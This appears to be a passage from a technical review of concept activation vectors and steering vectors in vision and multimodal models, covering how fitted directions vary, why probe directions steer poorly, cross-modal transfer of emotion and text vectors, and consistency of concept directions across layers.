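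v_regular = m_regular − m_absent

v_irregular = m_irregular − m_absent

Both vectors include the change from having no vascular structures to having some. If the three means were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two vectors would be 60 degrees and their cosine would be 0.5, even though they describe opposite conditions. Comparing regular structures directly with irregular ones is a better way to find what distinguishes the two conditions.

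Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of vectors gives meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical signs. A vector can correctly separate regular structures from no structures and still resemble the vector for irregular ones, so the shared component alone would not prove their conclusion. The low accuracy is a further reason to doubt the scores.

A vector for "wings" fitted against random comparison photographs, which mostly lack birds, will include whatever distinguishes birds from everything else. Using photographs of birds with hidden wings as the comparison removes much of that component. Testing the vector on other photographs, preferably of other species, is then necessary to show that the result isn't specific to the birds used for fitting.

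### Where the concept appears in the image

A direction can also depend on a concept's position. A convolutional network's activation is a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Nicolson and colleagues flattened this grid into one long vector before fitting a CAV, so each position had its own part of the CAV. The length of each part, which they call the spatial norm, indicates how much that position can contribute to the reading.

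When the stripes in the examples were always on the left, the spatial norms were largest there. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-sided vectors had high TCAV scores, while the right-sided ones often didn't differ reliably from random vectors. Such vectors can show whether a network treats the same concept differently depending on its position.

When the stripes' positions varied, the norms averaged over 30 vectors were even across the image. Individual vectors still weighted different areas more heavily, so one fitted vector may depend on position by accident. In the melanoma network, the vector for "dark borders" depended mainly on the top of the image. Flipping the examples at random improved the classifier's accuracy but barely changed the norms, which suggests that the network itself represents the borders unevenly.

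The recommended check, plotting the spatial norms, doesn't work for vision transformers. A preliminary experiment found that their TCAV scores also changed with position, though less than in a convolutional network. A text direction for CLIP has no separate part for each position because it applies to one embedding of the whole image. That embedding may still reflect position, which a user can check by mirroring the photographs and comparing the readings.

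### How much a fitted direction varies

Even with the same concept examples, different random comparison images give different vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks. The difference of means is the simplest case. If the concept examples are fixed and N comparison images are drawn at random, only the second mean varies, so

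variance of v = T / N

The variance here is the sum of the variances of the coordinates, and T is the same sum for the activations of individual comparison images. Doubling N halves the variance. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of vectors from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, falls at the same rate for large N under some technical assumptions.

The effect on the direction depends on how far the concept examples are from the average comparison image. If this distance is D, two vectors fitted with separate comparison sets will have a cosine of about

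D² / (D² + T/N)

in a space with many dimensions, because their errors are nearly at right angles to each other. For example, if D² is 0.25 and T is 1, the cosine is about 0.71 with 10 comparison images, 0.96 with 100 and 0.996 with 1,000. A concept that differs less from the average image needs more comparison images to reach the same stability.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rate on image, text and tabular models, including two layers of CLIP's image encoder. They varied N from 10 to 300 and fitted 50 vectors at each value. For logistic regression in the earlier CLIP layer, the variance followed the curve

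6.72 / N + 0.0788

This gives a variance of 0.75 for 10 images, 0.15 for 100 and 0.10 for 300, so going from 100 to 300 images reduces the variance by only about a third. Above roughly 85 images, the constant is larger than the term that shrinks as N grows. The theorem describes what happens as N grows without limit, so the constant may mean that 300 images are too few for the theorem to be accurate. In one layer of the image network ResNet-50, the variance for the difference of means followed 4.13/N with practically no constant, while logistic regression had a constant of 0.064.

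TCAV scores behave differently because they count only the sign of each image's sensitivity. Suppose a zebra photograph has a true sensitivity of 0.01, and the random choice of N comparison images adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1/√N. With 100 comparison images, the sign is wrong in about one draw in six. Many photographs this close to zero can keep the TCAV score unstable even when the vector hardly changes. In the earlier CLIP layer, the fitted standard deviation of the TCAV score fell from about 0.10 with 10 comparison images to 0.03 with 300. Most of what remained came from the fitted curve's constant term, which does not shrink as comparison images are added.

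Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means, with as many comparison images as the computing budget allows, to get a stable direction. Adding concept examples also made the directions more stable. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the comparison images among several runs and averaging the scores, because averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s.

None of this removes a systematic error. If all the example images of "wings" show birds and few of the comparison images do, adding more comparison images will produce a more stable direction for birds. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different example sets.

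A text direction doesn't have this sampling variance, because the encoder always returns the same vector for the same phrase. The direction does depend on the wording, but people choose templates rather than drawing them at random, so 1/N can't be used to decide how many to average. Averaging eighty templates for "wings" reduces the influence of any single template but doesn't remove the association with birds that they all share.

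## Whether text-derived directions change what the model sees or generates

As the example of stripes and grassland showed, overlap between concepts can make a good reading vector a poor steering vector. Variation in activations among the striped photographs, or among the plain ones, can have the same effect.

### Why the best classifier may steer badly

Suppose that two coordinates of an activation both rise with a photograph's contrast, and that only the first also rises with stripes. The mean difference between striped and plain photographs is then (1, 0). Within each group, let both coordinates have variance 1 and, because contrast affects both, a covariance of 0.8:

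Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Fisher's linear discriminant is then

w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

This vector, w, points about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. Its negative second entry subtracts the effect of contrast from the first coordinate, which makes w a better readout. If the activations in each group are Gaussian, w ranks a striped photograph above a plain one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the mean difference.

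Steering along w to raise the first coordinate by 1 also lowers the second by 0.8, so a later layer that reads contrast from the second coordinate would respond as if the photograph had become duller. The choice of vector can also reverse a TCAV result. If a class score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first coordinate and by 1 per unit of the second, its sensitivity is 0.5 along the mean difference but −0.3 along (1, −0.8).

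In the same example, w would steer better than the mean difference if the later layers happened to compute the same weighted sum as the classifier. A step of length 1 would then raise that sum by 3.56 along w but by only 2.78 along the mean difference. Decoder-as-a-Probe steers well by following the gradient of the output. A probe learns only from activations and labels, so it has no access to that gradient.

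Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's vector a filter and the vector along which the concept changes the activations a pattern. A filter predicts the concept label t from all coordinates of the activation together. A pattern comes from the reverse regression, which predicts each coordinate separately from the label:

v = cov(h, t) / var(t)

When the label has two values, this vector is parallel to the difference of means. It is also less sensitive to changes of scale than the filter. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the concept's coordinate by 1,000 in a toy experiment, only the filter's direction moved away from the concept's.

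Pahde and colleagues then tested image classifiers on concepts that they could add or remove, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. For each image, they subtracted the activation without the concept from the activation with it to get a true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, patterns had a higher average cosine with these true directions, while filters better separated images with the concept from images without it.

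This measure favours the difference of means, because the true direction is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. The result shows that filters differ from the change a concept makes to the activations, but not whether they also steer less well.

### Steering at equal side effects

A vector may appear to steer better merely because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each direction, they set the strength so that steering changed the models' next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same average amount. They compared a whole family of directions:

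w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), scaled to length 1

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the example above, setting λ = 1 reduces the angle between the direction and the mean difference from 39 to 22 degrees.

The concepts were truthfulness and positive sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered the model best were at least as close to the mean difference as those that best detected the concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference itself, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering tests used matched texts.

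Sadeghi and Becker didn't test images, and an equal effect on neutral sentences may not hold on other tasks. However, de Senneville and colleagues saw a similar split in a vision-language model, where the trained probe was the best method for reading object names but could hardly change them. The difference of means is therefore a better starting point for steering than a probe's vector.

### Changing how a model interprets a face

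Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether vectors from text can change what a model makes of a photograph. They studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The text consisted of stories that three models had written about each emotion. The images came from two collections of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and two sets of synthetic pictures. The procedure for finding a vector was as follows:

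1. Record the activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Average them over all of a picture's image tokens, or over a story's tokens from the 50th onwards.
2. Average the results over all examples of an emotion and subtract the mean of the six emotions.
3. Remove the main directions in which neutral examples vary, and scale the vector to length 1.

Text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31, though that is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The emotions were also arranged similarly within each set of vectors. A rotation fitted to match five text vectors with their image counterparts usually brought the sixth pair closer together too, with cosines of 0.29 to 0.53 for AffectNet and the synthetic pictures. RAF-DB's cosines were only 0.08 to 0.21, and its vectors placed disgust closer to happiness, unlike those from most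 other sources.

Xing and colleagues steered the models by adding a vector half as long as the average activation to every image token. They tested this on faces they had not used to find the vectors. In Qwen3-VL, image vectors from AffectNet raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. With natural logarithms, a rise of 4.96 multiplies the probability by about 143. When they replaced the image vectors with text vectors and changed nothing else, the effects were similar in all three models.

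Two vectors with a low cosine can still have similar effects if the later layers respond to only part of each vector. For example, an image vector (0.5, 0.87, 0) and a text vector (0.5, 0, 0.87) both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.25. If the later layers use only the first coordinate to determine the emotion, adding either vector has the same effect on the answer, because each raises that coordinate by 0.5. The second and third coordinates might represent properties of photographs and of stories that don't affect the answer.

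A ceiling could also make the effects look alike. A probability can't exceed 1, so an average rise of 4.96 is possible only if the emotions started at a geometric mean probability of less than 0.7 per cent. If both kinds of vector pushed the probability close to 1, a difference between their effects would be hard to see. Comparing the vectors at lower strengths would help rule this out.

General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In Qwen3-VL, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47 per cent of RAF-DB faces on average, but the predicted gender for only 2 per cent. Part of this gap could arise because the model predicts gender more confidently, so the same amount of steering changes fewer answers. Steering towards anger or fear also made the model more likely to choose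 "dangerous" over "safe", while steering towards happiness made it less likely to. These shifts may result from the changed emotion rather than being a separate side effect.

Xing and colleagues also removed the space spanned by the six vectors from the activations. This impaired emotion recognition substantially more than removing a random space with the same number of dimensions, which suggests that the model normally uses some of the information there. However, the random space is a weak control because removing it changes the activations very little. The six vectors are centred on their mean, so they span at most five dimensions, and five random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.12 per cent of an activation's squared length. A stricter comparison would remove directions for another concept that have just as much variance.

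Rajaram and colleagues found that word activations steered image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT no better than random vectors. Xing and colleagues got a better result, and any of three differences could explain why: they used newer models, averaged activations over many stories, and subtracted the mean for related emotions. If a single word's activation fails, it is therefore worth trying a more careful method before abandoning text-derived directions.

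### Steering generated pictures and text

Researchers can use unified multimodal models, which generate both images and text, to test whether the same vector changes both kinds of output. Shared weights don't guarantee that it will. *The Narrow Gate* reports that image and text embeddings are more separated in models trained from scratch to generate both than in models adapted from language models.

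Zeng and colleagues tested UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, while the other two models use tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels. For each of eight concepts, the researchers computed one vector from minimal pairs of sentences and another from pairs of edited images, and scaled both to length 1. They added a vector at four consecutive layers, or eight in Emu3.5. They steered only the generated image tokens for pictures, but for text they steered both the generated words and the words in the prompt that named the subject.

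Each concept had 20 neutral prompts. A picture prompt might describe a traffic cone in an empty car park, and the matching text prompt might ask for an account of a day in the city that mentioned a traffic cone. Gemini 3.7 Flash received each steered output and its unsteered counterpart, unlabelled, and picked the one that showed more of a quality such as happiness, or more of its opposite. Which of the two it was asked about was random, so it couldn't do well just by spotting damaged outputs. A tie counted as a failure.

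Three people reviewed each of 320 pairs to check the judge. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the reviewers' majority answer was 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the three possible answers were equally common, the judge and the majority would agree on about 75 per cent of pairs. That is good enough to compare averages over many concepts, but small differences for a single concept, measured on 20 prompts, are unreliable.

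The success rate averaged over a range of steering strengths gives each vector a score between 0 and 1. Recovery is the score of a vector from the other modality divided by that of a vector from the same modality:

recovery on images = score of text vector on images / score of image vector on images

The table shows the average recovery over the concepts for each range of layers.

| Model | Layers steered | Text vectors on images | Image vectors on text |
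|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR (36 layers) | 7–10 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UniAR | 16–19 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| UniAR | 25–28 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 (64 layers) | 12–19 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Emu3.5 | 28–35 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Emu3.5 | 44–51 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Liquid (28 layers) | 5–8 | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| Liquid | 12–15 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Liquid | 19–22 | 1.24 | 0.91 |

In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered an average of 84 per cent of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered an average of 74 per cent of the effect on text. The first average includes left versus right, for which text vectors recovered only 7 per cent. They averaged 95 per cent across the other seven concepts. The second average excludes left versus right because even text vectors hardly steered that concept in text.

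Text vectors worked best on images in the middle layers of all three models, so a user starting from a phrase would naturally try those layers first. Image vectors worked best on text in the early layers of UniAR and the late layers of the other two.

### Why a recovery can exceed 1

Text vectors steered images most successfully in UniAR, even though it had the lowest recovery, which is the text vectors' score divided by the image vectors' score. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors seem to steer images better than image vectors do, but the image vectors in these models are weak. In the middle layers, they scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on images, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying these scores by the average recoveries gives rough text-vector scores of 0.54 in Emu3.5, 0.55 in Liquid and 0.70 in UniAR.

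Some of the image vectors were also unstable. Zeng and colleagues fitted a separate vector on each half of the example pairs, and the two vectors nearly always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. The exceptions were the image vectors for emotion and left versus right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, with cosines between 0.45 and 0.84.

The two vectors can also differ in strength per unit of length, even when recovery is 1. For each model and type of vector, the researchers chose a range of strengths that ended just beyond the point where outputs broke down. For images, the range was 1.5 times as wide for text vectors as for image vectors in UniAR, and about three times as wide in the other two models. A user who adds a text vector at a strength that suits an image vector may therefore see too little change and wrongly conclude that the text vector doesn't work.

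Stronger steering also lowers quality, particularly in text. At the strength where the success rate for text peaked, fluency had fallen to about three quarters of its normal level, and it collapsed at higher strengths. Images kept about 90 per cent of their normal coherence at a strength that achieved over 90 per cent of the maximum success rate.

The cosine between text and image vectors only sometimes predicted how well the text vectors worked on images. In UniAR, it had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how much of the effect on images the text vectors recovered, but in the other two models the correlation was slightly negative and could be due to chance. Liquid's text and image vectors for emotion had a cosine of 0.02, no higher than random directions would have, yet the text vector recovered the full effect on images in the middle layers. This agrees with what Xing and colleagues found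 for faces.

### Which concepts transfer

The next table averages recovery over the three models and the three layer ranges.

| Concept | Text vectors on images | Image vectors on text |
|---|---|---|
| Sad or happy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Far or near | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
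| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Size transfers well from text to images but poorly from images to text, possibly because the image vector averages over all image tokens. Enlarging an object gives it more tokens and the background fewer, so the vector may partly represent that proportion rather than largeness. This can't be the whole explanation, because the edits for "near" also made the subject fill more of the frame, and the "near" vector still recovered 0.82 of the effect on text.

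Steering between left and right failed in almost every case. Only image vectors applied to images in UniAR had moderate success. This may be partly because the method adds the same vector to every image token. Moving a cup to the left requires different changes on the two sides of the picture, so a uniform vector can help only if the model treats it as an instruction about the whole layout.

Zeng and colleagues also tried concepts specific to one modality. A text vector for formal rather than colloquial language gave UniAR's pictures more formal clothing and a more luxurious, minimalist style. A vector from English to French sentences added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters and made people look more feminine. The transferred vectors therefore carry associations that neither the phrase nor the sentence pairs specify, and a user has to look at the generated pictures to discover them.

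### Earlier evidence of a one-way effect

Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wang and Li (2026), who reported in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* that text vectors transfer well to image generation but image vectors steer text poorly. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li worked mainly with BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating language and images. They also derived their image vectors from short text inputs and measured the effect on text with fixed-form questions instead of free descriptions.

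The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. Across all models and layers, Zeng and colleagues' average recovery was 1.04 for text vectors on images and 0.68 for image vectors on text. In the middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors recovered only 0.59 and 0.39. Wang and Li also tested some autoregressive models and found limited transfer to text in those too. Both studies support transfer from text to images, which is what someone starting with a phrase needs.

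### Better answers to spatial questions

Gan, Fu and colleagues used text vectors to make models more accurate in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They took the vectors from the text-only language models underlying three adapter-based models. Their most successful method averages the activations of words that express a concept, such as spatial relationships, and subtracts the average for other words in the same sentences. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on questions about spatial relationships from the benchmark CV-Bench.

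| Model | No steering | Vector on text tokens | Vector on image tokens | Vector on both | Best written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

The largest gain was 7.3 percentage points. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, in which case this gain would be 11 more correct answers. It is the best result from several combinations of method and token type, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

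These results are compatible with the failure to steer left versus right, because the vector used by Gan and colleagues represents spatial relationships as a topic and doesn't favour one side. A vector that pushed every answer towards "right" would correct some answers and make others wrong, with little net gain if both answers were equally common. A topic vector could instead make the model use spatial information it already has.

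Most of the improvement came from adding the vector to text tokens. Adding it only to image tokens raised scores by 2.7 and 3.3 points in two models and lowered them by 0.7 in the third. The vector may therefore mainly change how the models process the question rather than how they represent the image.

A smaller demonstration by Gan and colleagues gives more direct evidence about image tokens. They gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a direction for "red" to the image tokens. The direction came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only model. As they increased its strength, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

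### Steering what a driving model reports

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* is a useful comparison for the left–right result, although its vectors come from images. The researchers used a driving simulator to create sets of images that differed in only one respect: whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel was present, how many there were, which side something was on, or which way it faced. They trained linear probes on activations from six small models, then added or subtracted the probes' vectors while the models described a scene.

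In their examples, steering could remove a person from a description, turn one person into two, and change a truck's active blinker from left to right. It didn't work for the direction a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, which the probes had also detected poorly. The researchers say the rest of each description remained accurate, but when steering removed the person, a stop sign also became a yield sign, and when it doubled a traffic barrel, the model reported two traffic cones.

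Averaging activations can also hide information about position. For a truck's blinker at a short distance, probes on activations averaged over the whole picture stayed close to chance throughout the vision encoder. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately, probes on two of the encoders scored 73 and 85 per cent at 5 metres, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The arrangement of the tokens can therefore contain information about position that a single vector shared by all of them does not capture.

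In the language model's middle layers, results from probes on the averaged image tokens together with the prompt's last token rose from about 10 to 90 per cent at short distances. The researchers' left–right steering examples also added the vector to the last token, at layer 27. Zeng and colleagues had no equivalent of this in image generation, where a change of side has to appear in the positions of the image tokens.

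In some tests, a probe found the correct answer in the model's activations, but the model answered wrongly. The researchers call this a cognitive failure, and they call it a perceptual failure when no linear probe finds the information.

### What a successful edit proves

If adding a vector αv changes the output as intended, and adding random vectors of the same length doesn't, some later part of the model responds to αv. How much more one can conclude depends on where the vector was added. If αv is added at the last position, the residual stream carries it to the unembedding matrix, so αv can raise a word's score even if none of the remaining layers respond to it.

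Adding the vector only to image tokens excludes this shortcut, because the effect must then reach the answer through attention. The emotion and pedestrian-removal experiments used image tokens at the language model's first layer, so they are better evidence than the blinker example that the model interpreted the picture differently. In the unified models, the vector is added directly to the tokens being generated, so the results show control over what the model produces but don't show how it would interpret a photograph.

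Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction for the concept. In the three-dimensional example above, any vector with 0.5 as its first coordinate has the same effect, whatever its other coordinates. Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction either, since an added vector may activate a mechanism that ordinary photographs don't. Removing the direction and measuring what the model can no longer do tests this more directly, although other parts of the model might compensate for the loss. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) infers such compensation from its steering experiments, but acknowledges that confirming it would also require observing the model's internal activity.

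A failed edit is even harder to interpret, because the strength may be wrong, the layer may be too early or too late, or the concept may need different changes at different image tokens. A user could fit the vector on the tokens from one half of the image and add it only there before concluding that the model lacks a direction for "left".

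## How the direction changes from layer to layer

An edit that fails at one layer may work at another, and vectors fitted for the same concept at two layers may differ in meaning. Cosine similarity is of little use for comparing these vectors if the layers have different coordinates or widths. A better test is whether the two vectors have the same effect on the rest of the network.

### When vectors at two layers are equivalent

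Let f(h) be the activation that the network computes at the later layer from an activation h at the earlier one. For vectors v₁ and v₂ at the two layers, the consistency condition of Nicolson and colleagues is then

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂

for every input. If f is linear, with f(h) = Mh + b, the consistent partner of v₁ is Mv₁.

This rule fails for nonlinear layers because the effect of adding v₁ depends on the starting point. Suppose f is a ReLU on one coordinate and v₁ is 0.5. Adding v₁ raises the output by 0.5 if h is 1, by 0.3 if h is −0.2, and by 0 if h is −1, so no single v₂ fits all three cases. A sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Adding v₁ repeatedly would have to add v₂ to the output each time, which would eventually take it outside that range unless v₂ were zero.

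Nicolson and colleagues prove which functions allow consistent vectors. A short version of the argument takes any matrix M with Mv₁ = v₂ and defines g(h) = f(h) − Mh. Then

g(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ − Mh − v₂ = g(h)

so f must be a linear function plus a function that repeats itself after every step of v₁. Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network would repeat itself at exactly the spacing of a concept vector.

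However, a function that doesn't change along v₁ also meets the condition. This matters for transformers, where f(h) = h + U(h) and U is the sum of the updates from the layers in between. If those updates don't depend on the component along v₁, the same vector is consistent at both layers, even if U is otherwise highly nonlinear. The updates are unlikely to be exactly independent of that component, because transformer layers usually rescale the activation before using it, and adding v₁ changes the activation's length. But a vector could remain nearly consistent over a few layers that make little use of the concept.

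### Measuring the inconsistency

Nicolson and colleagues measured how far real vectors are from meeting the condition with the consistency error:

error = ‖f(h + v₁) − (f(h) + v₂)‖

They scaled each vector to 1 per cent of the average activation length at its layer, so that the altered activations stayed realistic. For v₁ they used an ordinary CAV, and for v₂ they compared several choices:

- an ordinary CAV for the same concept, fitted at the later layer
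- an optimised vector, which gradient descent adjusts to make the error as small as possible
- a projected vector, f(v₁), which comes from running v₁ through the layers as if it were an activation
- a CAV fitted to separate one set of random images from another
- a random direction.

For "striped" near the end of a ResNet-50, none of the choices brought the error to zero. The optimised vector had a smaller error than the ordinary CAV, and the random vectors had larger ones. Changing the length of v₂ did not substantially change the smallest error.

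Some error is unavoidable in a nonlinear network, so the ranking is more informative than the fact that the error isn't zero. The CAV at the later layer reproduces part of the earlier CAV's effect, but another vector reproduces more of it. The v₂ that minimises the average squared error is the average of f(h + v₁) − f(h) over many inputs. A user who wants to carry a direction forward can compute this average instead of fitting a new vector. This average preserves the effect of v₁ as well as possible, including the effect of anything unwanted in v₁.

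### Opposite answers from neighbouring layers

Nicolson and colleagues used the artificial Elements images to test whether the concept "cross" affects the class "solid red squares". The TCAV score indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The negative influence is expected, because a cross isn't a square. Poorly fitted concept classifiers are an unlikely explanation for the change, because the classifiers for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate on test images at every layer they used.

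The chain rule shows how this can happen. Let z be the class score and J the Jacobian of f at h. The sensitivities at the two layers are

S₁ = ∇z(f(h)) · Jv₁

S₂ = ∇z(f(h)) · v₂

The sensitivities at the two layers are equal if v₂ = Jv₁, but even a small difference between v₂ and Jv₁ can reverse the sign. Suppose the gradient at the later layer is (−1, 1), Jv₁ is (1, 1.5) and v₂ is (1.5, 1). Jv₁ and v₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.92, yet the sensitivity is 0.5 at the earlier layer and −0.5 at the later one.

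In ResNet-50, the classifiers for "striped" were more than 96 per cent accurate at all the layers tested. The TCAV scores indicated that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely at a late layer, but earlier layers indicated no sensitivity. To measure how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues used the score

|2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. A score of 1 means that all layers agree on the direction of the effect, and 0 means that they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet concepts and classes. In 23 per cent of the Elements cases and 14 per cent of the ImageNet cases, the score was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

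Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. When they synthesised images to match the vectors for "car", the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. They recommend fitting vectors at several layers. In their tests, they concentrated on later layers, where classifiers tended to be more accurate. They left out the last layer because, if everything after a layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image and each vector's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

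### Fusing the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by combining the vectors from all the layers into a global concept activation vector. They train the method in three stages:

1. For each layer, an autoencoder compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length (4,096 numbers for two of the networks and 2,048 for the third) and learns to restore them.
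2. A second network brings the compressed vectors for one concept at different layers closer together, and pushes them away from vectors fitted on random images.
3. An attention network combines the aligned vectors and averages the result. The decoders from the first stage then turn this global vector back into one vector per layer, which replaces the original CAV in the TCAV test.

In the third stage, the loss includes the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. A second term, weighted a third as much, keeps each restored vector similar to the one its layer's decoder produces from the aligned vector before fusion.

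He and colleagues tested the method on three convolutional networks, using textures such as "striped" and "honeycombed". The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 combinations of network, class and concept. The table shows some of the results for the class "zebra".

| Network | Concept | Mean score, before | Mean score, after | Standard deviation, before | Standard deviation, after |
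|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogleNet | Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| GoogleNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |

The smaller spread is weak evidence that the vectors are better, because the method is trained directly to reduce it and because it would also shrink if every vector became equally uninformative. A fairer test is whether relevant concepts stand out more. In GoogleNet, the lead of "striped" over "zigzagged" grew from 0.14 to 0.20, but in MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" still scored higher than "striped". For the class "honeycomb" in MobileNetV2, the lead of "honeycombed" over "stratified" fell from 0.10 to almost nothing.

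Two other tests are less circular. In the first, the fused method's maps of where the "striped" vector responded were more concentrated on the zebra and included less sky. In the second, He and colleagues altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer resembled those for "striped". This raised the ordinary TCAV score at that layer from 0.52 to 0.96, but the fused method's score only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the gap was smaller: the ordinary score rose by 62 per cent and the fused score by 43 per cent.

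The global vector belongs to a space that the autoencoders created, so it doesn't describe any layer of the model, and a user can't add it to an activation. The restored vectors have the right number of coordinates for their layers, but the training doesn't require them to meet the consistency condition. If stripes raise the zebra score at one layer and have no effect at another, forcing the two scores to agree hides a real difference between the layers. Before using a restored vector, one should check that it still separates images with the concept from images without it at that layer.

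### Evidence that text and images meet late

At some layers of an adapter-based model, the text-derived vector for a word matches the image tokens that show the same thing. Researchers have usually found this match in the middle to late layers of the language model.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to image tokens and looked for the layer where the resulting words best matched the object at that position. On average, this was layer 25.7 of 33 in LLaVA 1.5 and layer 25.1 of 29 in Qwen2-VL-2B. But early layers may use different coordinates from the output layer, so the logit lens can miss earlier matches.

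In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders for the language model's own features instead of the output vectors. At each layer, they measured how accurately the autoencoder could rebuild the image tokens and what share of its features the tokens activated. If image tokens resemble text, the error should be low and few features should be active. They also gave GPT-4o the descriptions of the three most active features and asked whether any of them strongly matched something in the image. The error and the share of active features were high in early layers and fell only in later ones.

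These measurements concern the whole activation, but a concept direction uses only one component of it, so a high reconstruction error doesn't rule out a usable direction. Suppose an image token is u + 3w, where u and w have length 1, u is the text direction for "striped", and w is at right angles to everything the autoencoder can represent. The autoencoder misses at least 90 per cent of the token's squared length, but the token's dot product with u is still exactly 1.

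The timing also depends on the model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the two measurements and found late alignment in a Gemma model, but none at any depth in a LLaMA model. Adding constraints from the autoencoder to the training made image tokens as easy to rebuild as text, and in one model it did so from the first layer.

Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image and text tokens together at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT. People compared the images and the text that activated each feature, and the share of features with the same meaning in both rose with depth. This rise supports a gradual change, but the share only measures how many features the two kinds of token have in common, so individual concepts could match in much earlier layers.

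### Synthesising an image from a word's vector

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* tests individual concepts directly. It synthesises an image from a word's vector in Gemma 3 4B as follows:

1. Take the word's centred vector at the chosen layer.
2. Start with a plain grey image, 448 pixels square, and compute a weighted average of its centred image tokens at that layer.
3. Adjust the image to raise the cosine between this average and the word's vector, and repeat for 600 steps.
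4. Show the result to GPT-5, which played no part in the search, and ask what it depicts.

An unrestricted search would probably find patterns that exploit quirks of Gemma and look like noise to any other model. To make this less likely, the researchers build the image from layers of many resolutions, from 8 by 8 pixels upwards, and randomly shift it and add noise during the search. When GPT-5 recognizes the resulting image, this is evidence that the word's vector contains real visual information.

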